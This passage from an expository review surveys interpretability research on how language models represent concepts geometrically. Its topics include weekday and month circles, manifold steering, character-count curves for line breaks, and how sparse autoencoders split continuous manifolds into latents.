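In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that for any category with a fixed set of values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, the vectors for the values are the corners of a simplex, the simplest flat-sided shape with that many corners. Two values make a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. The seven days would make a simplex that needs six dimensions, but the theory doesn't address their calendar order. They prove that the vectors form a simplex if, for every way of dividing probability among the values, some context leads the model to divide it that way. They also predict that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is at right angles to the vector for the broad one.

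Other networks also produce this shape. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes an older result called neural collapse, in which networks trained to classify inputs end up with each category at a corner of a simplex in the final layer.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that this geometry appears almost everywhere. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each made up of random objects, and again found simplices and right angles. The vector for joy was at right angles to the vector for sadness, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. Random vectors from an untrained model had the same geometry.

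Part of the reason is a step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can put the token vectors at right angles to one another. In an example adapted from Golechha and colleagues, there are six such tokens, a to f. The first three are "bleggs", and a is the only "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors, "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the step from "blegg" to "lant" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Although "blegg" and "lant" are meaningless categories, these two vectors are at right angles, as the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal".

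Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make every pair exactly perpendicular. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.02 from zero. Lee and colleagues add that comparing "animal" with a random vector r doesn't support the finding. The cosine between "mammal" − r and r is far from zero (about −0.71 if the vectors are equally long), but only because the difference contains −r. They also point out that the theory covers only the last layer.

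The simplex prediction is also very hard to refute, because seven random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex. They fail to only if they fit into five dimensions or fewer, just as three points fail to form a triangle only if they lie on one line. It would be more informative to test whether days that are closer together in the week have corners that are closer together. In a regular simplex, Monday would be as far from Tuesday as from Thursday.

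### A feature that needs two dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tried to define when a feature really needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
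- The feature is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. Their example is a separate direction for each breed of dog, with only one active at a time.

A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible. A simplex with its own direction for each day is reducible and would count as several simpler features. A smooth circle is irreducible because its coordinates are never independent and no arc of it lies on a straight line. However the circle is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

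Taken strictly, the definition also makes seven exact points on a circle reducible, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. The gaps between the days therefore affect whether the ring counts as a single feature. Real data never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share under any rotation, 0.95 bits for the days. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin band around a line, 47.5% for the days. They note that a filled-in ring would lower the second score and make the feature look less like a mixture.

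To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. They ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on a combination of the two scores. The group for days of the week came 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the group for months 28th. All three formed circles, and the days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

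They then tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which the models completed 31 and 29 out of 49 correctly. Using the five directions along which the hidden states varied most, they fitted a linear map that sends day number j to the point

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

They moved the hidden state at "Monday" to another day's point on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they tried a grid of positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the position's angle determined which day the model started from.

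These experiments show that the plane encodes the day of the week, but they provide little evidence about the points between days. The main intervention replaced one day's point with another's. The grid included points in between, but Engels and colleagues recorded only the highest-scoring day at each one, which is always one of the seven.

They noticed that the days sat in clumps at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, so they examined the gaps separately. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday", which shifted the hidden state at layer 30 towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which shifted it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle can represent time continuously.

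### Smooth steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave stronger evidence for continuity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven resulting centroids.

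They also drew a curve through the model's average outputs for the seven answers. Each output consisted of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens, and they measured the distance between two outputs p and q as

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ ÷ √2

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the hidden states. The 0.99 is less striking than it looks because, if the days are in the same order and about equally spaced on both curves, the distance along either curve depends mostly on the number of days between two points.

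The steering results are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved hidden states from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. The straight path cut through the middle of the ring, and the probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, which they call teleportation. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones, which averaged 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight path.

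They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for hidden states that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the curve through the centroids, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight paths.

Steering along the curve clearly produces more orderly outputs. But the curve between two centroids is an interpolation, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's hidden states ever occupy those points without steering. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so little computation remains that could turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Wurgaft and colleagues mention that their tasks were simple in that the answers were the concepts themselves.

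### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, drew the same kind of curve but changed the hidden states much earlier. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and steered the hidden state at the day's name at layer 2. They then measured the effect at the full stop, at layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. To move a hidden state a to position u on the curve, they replaced it with

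a + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is the point on the curve and c is the centroid for the day in the sentence. This leaves the sentence's other information in place.

The new sentences include no questions about days because requiring a day as the answer might by itself make the output discrete. The model assigned 74% of its next-token probability to names of days in the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, but only 2% in the new sentences.

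In equal increments around the ring, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, so over the full circle the output looked like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother curve. The steps became more pronounced the more layers the change passed through, as the plateaus in GPT-2 Large did.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast on the original questions, but their early and late interventions differed in token as well as depth. The hidden state at "Monday" holds the day in the question, while the one at the last token eventually holds the answer. Steering at "Monday" produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the last token did not work until layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. Some of the difference between steps and smooth change may therefore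 come from steering an answer instead of an input.

They also measured sensitivity directly with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the later hidden state changes with each number in the earlier one. The table's overall size measures how strongly the later state responds to small changes in the earlier one, across all directions. They computed it on a grid covering the ring, its interior and some space outside. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these low regions extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

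The next table shows how much more sensitive the models were between the days than at them. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the seven centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

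The effect is large only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is nearly absent in other directions. If each day had its own stable region, we might expect a hidden state between two days to be clearly more sensitive to pushes in every direction. The 12% difference in Llama supports this only modestly. The results along the ring are much stronger evidence that the model treats a range of positions as the same day.

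The seven steps could also arise because the days have seven tokens. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the days' names from the output (14 tokens, counting versions with and without a leading space). The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained, and they also appeared in random sets of other tokens. The tokens that showed the pattern most clearly were no more similar to the days' names than random tokens were, so interference from the names is unlikely to explain the pattern.

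### What lies between two days

The gaps between the days could still represent in-between values. If they do, some text should produce hidden states in those gaps. Gupta and colleagues tested three possible sources of such states: the time of day, uncertainty about the day, and anything else in ordinary text.

To test the effect of the time of day, they varied the hour in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The hidden states varied with the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Within the plane, early hours shifted the hidden state slightly towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as in the earlier test on Mistral. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

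Even a small shift could affect the model's predictions, so they tested it on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the average predicted hour from the next-token probabilities. Moving the hidden state halfway to a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then took the difference between hidden states for "late" and "early" phrases, removed the part that ran along the ring, and moved the hidden state equally far in the remaining direction. This shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents and uses the time of day, but in a different direction from the ring. This undercuts Engels and colleagues' interpretation of their "very early" and "very late" phrases.

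Uncertainty is a more natural candidate because networks trained on Mess3 represent a belief split between two states as a point between two corners. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the balance between the two days and read the hidden state at the full stop.

For splits between two days, the hidden states formed two groups, one on each named day's spoke, and moved towards the centre as the split became more even. If the model had simply averaged the two days, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would have been on Tuesday's spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 times the radius of the ring, while the average angle to the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of the angle between neighbouring days. The same pattern appeared in five other sets of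 prompts, including ones with percentages and odds.

This suggests a combination of discrete and graded values. The angle picks out one of seven days, and the distance from the centre varies with how strongly the text indicates that day. A dictionary with one entry per day and a variable strength would describe this well. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, which test the question about the gaps most directly. Their spokes are so close that the groups did not separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test whether moving a hidden state along a spoke changes the model's certainty, so the model may not store the odds at the full stop.

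Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from ordinary web text, each ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and examined the rest. At first, the gaps between days looked full, because the hidden states for a single day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

Much of this scatter came from the preceding text rather than the day. The researchers replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven hidden states for the same preceding text. Changing the text moved all seven together and sometimes made the ring larger or smaller, but rarely rotated it. When the researchers subtracted each text's average from its seven hidden states, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the states formed seven distinct groups.

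If each day were a separate region, the gaps between days should have been visible without this correction, at least in the plane of the ring. The result is better described by a hidden state that is the sum of two parts, one for the context and one for one of the seven days. The test also favours discreteness, because every excerpt ended in a day's name. A text that implies a day without naming it, or that describes the night between two days, might be more likely to produce a hidden state in one of the gaps.

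Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The tokens for the days account for a substantial part of the staircase. Nobody yet knows what causes activation plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the hidden states that a model produces naturally. The interpolated curve may pass through places that a better curve would avoid, although this would also be a reason against using such curves to interpret a model. They studied only one concept, which already has seven discrete values, so they suggest testing concepts such as colour next.

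### Adding days without turning the circle

Another argument for the circle is that it would be useful for arithmetic. A model could add three days to Friday by turning three sevenths of the way round, and small networks trained only on this kind of addition do use circles. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead finds the month six months after August, for example, by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

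They first located the addition by using DAS to search each layer for the subspace that held a given quantity, such as the starting month. Just before the feedforward block of layer 18, they could replace the starting month or the number of months to add at the last token with over 95% success. After this block, they could no longer replace either of these cleanly, but they could replace the result, so the addition seems to take place in that block. But they found no reliable circle of days or months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

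To check that the result was an ordinary number, the researchers swapped parts of hidden states between tasks. When they moved the part that held the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they moved the part from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Such swaps produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both correspond to September. Even when it named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum.

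Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86%. The neurons do use circles, but these follow the decimal system. On one circle, numbers that differ by 10, such as 14 and 24, share a position. Others repeat every 2, 5, 20, 50 or 100, and together the circles identify the sum.

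This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day at its own token, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at every layer they tested. Replacing Monday with Thursday at that token would change the answer whether the model then rotated a circle or added two numbers. The intervention therefore shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it calculates with the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and forward addition, and they don't explain how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

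### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur together. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics must have coordinates that rise and fall like sines and cosines through the calendar. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle.

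The same reasoning works for seven days. Suppose the dot product of two days' vectors is 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. After one subtracts the average, the coordinates of day number j come in three pairs, each proportional to

(cos(2πkj/7), sin(2πkj/7)), with k = 1, 2 or 3

| Pair | Order in which the days go round | Share of the variation |
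|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Calendar order | 62% |
| k = 2 | In steps of two positions | 25% |
| k = 3 | In steps of three positions | 14% |

A two-dimensional plot shows only the first pair, which is a ring in calendar order. The seven vectors span six dimensions, so they are also the corners of a simplex. If all pairs of different days had the same dot product, the three shares would be equal and the simplex would be regular. The ring and the simplex can therefore describe the same seven points, and neither description requires other points between the seven.

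Karkada and colleagues tested how robust the circle is by removing all the statistics on months occurring together. Word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern, so the order of the months can be recovered from these words alone. Number words, which have no season, did not work as a substitute for the seasonal words.

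They also cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), who found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and showed that autoencoders learn circular arrangements from them. The proofs by Karkada and colleagues cover word embeddings, not language models, whose hidden states also depend on context. But the predicted circle matches the one they found in a language model. The model's circle also became rounder from layer to layer when the context made clear that "May" was a month.

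Their explanation allows other words to fall in the gaps. It treats the time of year as a continuous variable on which seasonal words also have positions, so a word for a season or a holiday could fall between two months, even if no month's name does. A similar test for the days of the week would be to check whether "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday.

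## Quantities that vary continuously

A model could keep one state for each of the seven days of the week, but temperature, age and colour vary continuously. If a model represents them along smooth curves, a finite list of units for them may reflect the researcher's method more than the model.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of such a curve is about how a model predicts line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last line break, work out the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

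Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability. In their main example, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", didn't fit because it needed ten characters, including its space and full stop. The model gave a line break a probability of 79%.

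When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to account for 95% of their variation. A linear regression on the hidden states after an early layer also recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest that a single direction holds the count. The two results are compatible because one direction can track the count even when most of the variation lies in others, just as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

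The curve seems to be a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for every count. Along a straight line, 150 counts would need a lot of room to stay distinguishable, and the model rescales its hidden states before each block, which removes most differences in length. Separate directions would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and separates most of the distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues got similar ripples in a simulation where points on a sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest.

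They had found the character count by looking at latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Two or three were usually active at a time, and their relative strengths indicated where the count lay between them. Together, the ten latents closely reconstructed the whole curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

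Classifiers trained to predict the exact character count were typically off by about five characters. The hidden states for 42 characters therefore overlap with those for 40 or 45, at least as far as a linear classifier can tell. Character counts are whole numbers, so the curve could in principle have consisted of 150 separate states instead. The days of the week did form seven distinct groups once researchers subtracted the effect of the context.

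The model also uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count in those dimensions alone.

### Comparing the count with the line width

An attention head compares a vector from the current token with one from each earlier token, and attends most to the token whose vector gives the largest dot product. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores each line's width on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. A head can detect the approaching margin by rotating one curve relative to the other.

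Suppose a count of i characters lies at an angle of i degrees on a circle, and a width of k characters at k degrees. If the head rotates the count by 5 degrees, its dot product with the width is cos(k − i − 5). This is largest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count and the width were each a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak.

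Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. They come in groups of about three with different offsets, because one head isn't enough. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the sum of the three outputs distinguished all the values. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

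The researchers used their account to look for a way to mislead the model. The string "@@" marks positions in records of code changes, and some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@". Inserting this string into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction.

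*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) looked for the same curve in open models. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.72 to 0.87 in five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.49 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.36 in GPT-2. Size did not explain the differences. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted 64% of line breaks correctly, compared with 20% for the much larger GPT-2 XL, perhaps because their training texts differed. The strongest latents again peaked at different counts across the whole line, but their automatically generated descriptions often omitted that they tracked position.

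*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a three-dimensional version of the curve at layer 5 had little effect at ordinary line widths and increased the error only as lines got wider. It is therefore unclear how much models rely on the curve. The count may have reached later layers by another route, or the remaining dimensions may have been enough.

### Sums of manifolds

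A hidden state contains much more than a character count, so a theory of curves also has to explain how they combine. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use what they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

h = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each m is a point on a different manifold from a finite list, and only a few of the manifolds contribute to any one hidden state. One manifold might be a loop of hues and another a curve of temperatures. A manifold can also be a ray, which is a half-line that starts at the origin and runs in a direction w. Each point on the ray is xw for some strength x ≥ 0. If all the manifolds are rays, the formula becomes h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …, which is the dictionary reading, so the linear representation hypothesis is a special case. In the general case the list is still finite, but one entry can hold a continuous range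 of values that no single direction describes.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the formula as a working model and don't claim that real networks obey it. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, would explain a curve as several atoms whose strengths vary together.

To find manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues used prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and "They are 40 years old." and varied only the number. At layer 19, the hidden states for temperatures and for ages lay along open curves, and those for years formed a helix. The states for about 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it. When the researchers moved a hidden state step by step through the average states for different temperatures, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. As in the weekday steering experiments, the states between the averages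 were interpolated, so the model may never produce them when it reads text.

### A circle with 2, 8 or 50 latents

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold: capture, shattering and dilution. Suppose each hue is a point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle.

| | Latents | Active at any one hue | How the latents occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Together at nearly every hue |
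| Shattering | 8 | 1 | Never together |
| Dilution | 50 | 10 | Near neighbours together, opposite hues never |

In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold. Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild every point exactly:

(cos θ, sin θ) = (−1, −1) + (1 + cos θ)(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)(0, 1)

The constant (−1, −1) is necessary because strengths can't be negative, and the SAE's own constant b can supply it. Neither latent stands for a hue, so a person would have to look at both to understand either. Another drawback is that both latents must stay active on text unrelated to colour to cancel the constant. Two more latents in the opposite directions would avoid this.

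In shattering, the eight latents point at hues 45 degrees apart, and each is active only on its own arc. A person could label them "orange", "green" and so on. With the best activation strength at every point, the latents reconstruct 95% of the circle's variation, but the error halfway between two adjacent latents is 38% of the radius.

In dilution, the 50 latents are 7.2 degrees apart, and each is active over an arc of 72 degrees. The reconstruction can be excellent, but many latents are nearly redundant, and no single latent or small fixed group represents hue. Bhalla and colleagues consider this the worst case for interpretability.

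The number of latents alone doesn't determine the regime. Fifty latents could also shatter the circle into arcs of 7.2 degrees, with a largest error of about 6% of the radius, and 500 would reduce that error to 0.6%. A finite list can therefore describe the circle to any precision, even though the circle has no separate parts, so a good reconstruction from 50 latents isn't evidence that the model represents 50 separate hues. Clear labels aren't evidence of this either, because "orange" would name a real range of colours wherever the SAE put the borders.

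### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments, in a 128-dimensional space and made each vector by adding together points from four of them. They then trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer could be active, and the SAEs moved towards dilution when more could. Even at the best setting, four latents could not have captured everything, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average.

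The experiment used SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, trained on Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, the most useful latents were selected one by one to test how well they could reconstruct it together. The reconstruction kept improving even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which points to dilution. Individual latents were most active on particular stretches of the manifold, much as in the character count.

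Most SAEs had some latents that tracked the decade of a year and others that tracked its last digit, becoming active every ten years. These latents are harder to dismiss as arbitrary pieces of a curve, because they could reflect a real division in the model. Years are written as strings of digits, so the model receives this continuous quantity in discrete parts.

### Putting the pieces back together

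If an SAE has scattered a manifold over many latents, one could try to find out which of them belong together. The similarity of their directions is a poor guide, because two latents that span a circle may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of activity s is then

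p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The number Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Without that adjustment, two unrelated latents could appear linked only because both tend to occur with a third.

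The J values within a manifold are mostly positive in capture, mostly negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution. The method therefore groups latents by the magnitude of J and ignores its sign, since two latents that never occur together may be neighbouring pieces of one curve.

This measure clearly separated nine latents from the manifolds for colours, days and temperatures into their three groups, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Similarity of direction did not separate them clearly, although Engels, Michaud and colleagues had used it to find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping a workaround, because latents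 that respond to several things at once make the pattern less clear.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) also tried it, using correlations and an Ising-style method on SAEs for vision models, but "without great success", as they report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. On artificial data, their best regrouping method recovered manifolds with an average R² of 0.65 when the concepts occurred independently and 0.59 when some tended to occur together.

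An alternative is to build the manifolds in from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single directions in an SAE with blocks of a few directions each. A block is active or inactive as a whole, but the hidden state's position inside it can vary freely. On artificial data, blocks recovered individual manifolds with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary SAE. In tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram, the R² was 0.77 for blocks and 0.36 for an ordinary SAE, and some manifolds split between two blocks in some runs but not in others. The only real models to which either group applied the method were vision models. The researcher also has to choose the number of blocks and the number of dimensions in each.

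### When a longer list only covers the curve more finely

Shattering and dilution could also explain why longer lists remain incomplete. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the training loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. With four latents at right angles, two of them can rebuild any point exactly, but a point halfway between them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With eight latents, the total at the halfway point is 1.08, and with 50 it is 1.002. Adding latents therefore lowers the penalty even though four already give a perfect reconstruction. Each extra latent lowers it by less than the one before, but on a very common manifold even a tiny decrease may reduce the training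 loss more than a latent for a rare feature would.

To find out when this becomes a problem, Michaud and colleagues assumed two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1 ÷ i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to 1 ÷ n^β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents on one manifold keep paying off for a long time. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the length of the list, N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

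N^((1+β) ÷ (1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, making the list 100 times as long yields only about 29 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation, and their results give some reason to doubt it. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, adding latents to the SAEs stopped helping after about two per dimension. A likely reason is that a latent becomes active when the hidden state reaches far enough in its direction, so the width of the arc it covers changes with the concept's strength. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent covers 26 degrees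 on either side at a radius of 1, 63 degrees at a radius of 2, and nothing at a radius of 0.5.

Public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B don't show much crowding either. Fifty latents spaced evenly around a circle would each have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their neighbours. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE Michaud and colleagues checked, all of those neighbours were inactive. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that the latents covering the character-count curve had very similar ranges in crosscoders of different sizes. They did see some splitting, where three latents all covered about 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width.

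### Why two runs might return different pieces

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest why SAEs with different random starts learn different latents. Rotating all eight latents on the circle by 20 degrees gives an equally good set. When they compared SAEs of different designs, individual latents matched poorly, but the SAEs' overall activity on hidden states from a single manifold was strongly aligned.

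However, a simple circle can't account for the mismatches that Paulo and Belrose found. Rotating eight evenly spaced latents by 22.5 degrees moves them as far as possible from their old positions, but each still has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart, above Paulo and Belrose's matching threshold of 0.7. The explanation works better for features with more dimensions. For example, three latents at right angles to each other can be rotated so that one has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of the original three.

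The character count may be a special case in which the pieces are stable, because it has a starting point, unlike a circle. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the latents, which would explain why crosscoders of different sizes agreed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) tested the broader idea with 96 SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialization. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Yet the directions of these unstable latents together spanned much the same subspace in every run. In a test on artificial data, 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

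This supports the view that runs can divide up a shared space differently, but the space in GPT-2 was large, unlike a curve in six dimensions. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents filled about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The unstable latents also had little effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that every unstable latent comes from runs dividing a shared space differently.

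### Discrete detectors on a continuous curve

Even if a quantity lies on a smooth curve, later parts of the model may read it through a finite set of detectors, such as the neurons in a feedforward block. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that some neurons in Gemma 3 4B were most active around particular character counts, in layers where the averages formed a smooth spiral. These neurons, unlike latents, are part of the model itself, and switching them off slightly reduced the accuracy of line breaks.

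Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that could play a similar role. Some are active near the end of a line whatever the next word is, while later ones are active only if the next word won't fit. The outcome is also discrete, since the model must either break the line or continue it. The image classifier InceptionV1 provides a precedent. It has well-known neurons that each respond to curved edges at certain angles, and Fel and colleagues found that they all read from one continuous manifold.

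Models also use such curves without detectors. The attention heads in Haiku rotate the character-count curve with a single linear map, and one flat boundary can then handle every combination of space left and word length. The neurons in Gemma had a small effect. Where detectors exist, their ranges overlap, so the same count activates several of them, and the strengths of those activations still carry graded information. A finite set of detectors would therefore not divide the quantity into a finite set of values.

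Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but the description in latents is more complicated. If the count and the line width had ten latents each, describing how a head compares them could take up to 100 connections, while the geometric description needs one rotation. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax". But they had made little progress when they tried to find the mechanism without latents, partly because they didn't know that the model stored the line width separately, at the line breaks. They learned where to look for the curve from the list of latents.

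## The concepts a model can put into words

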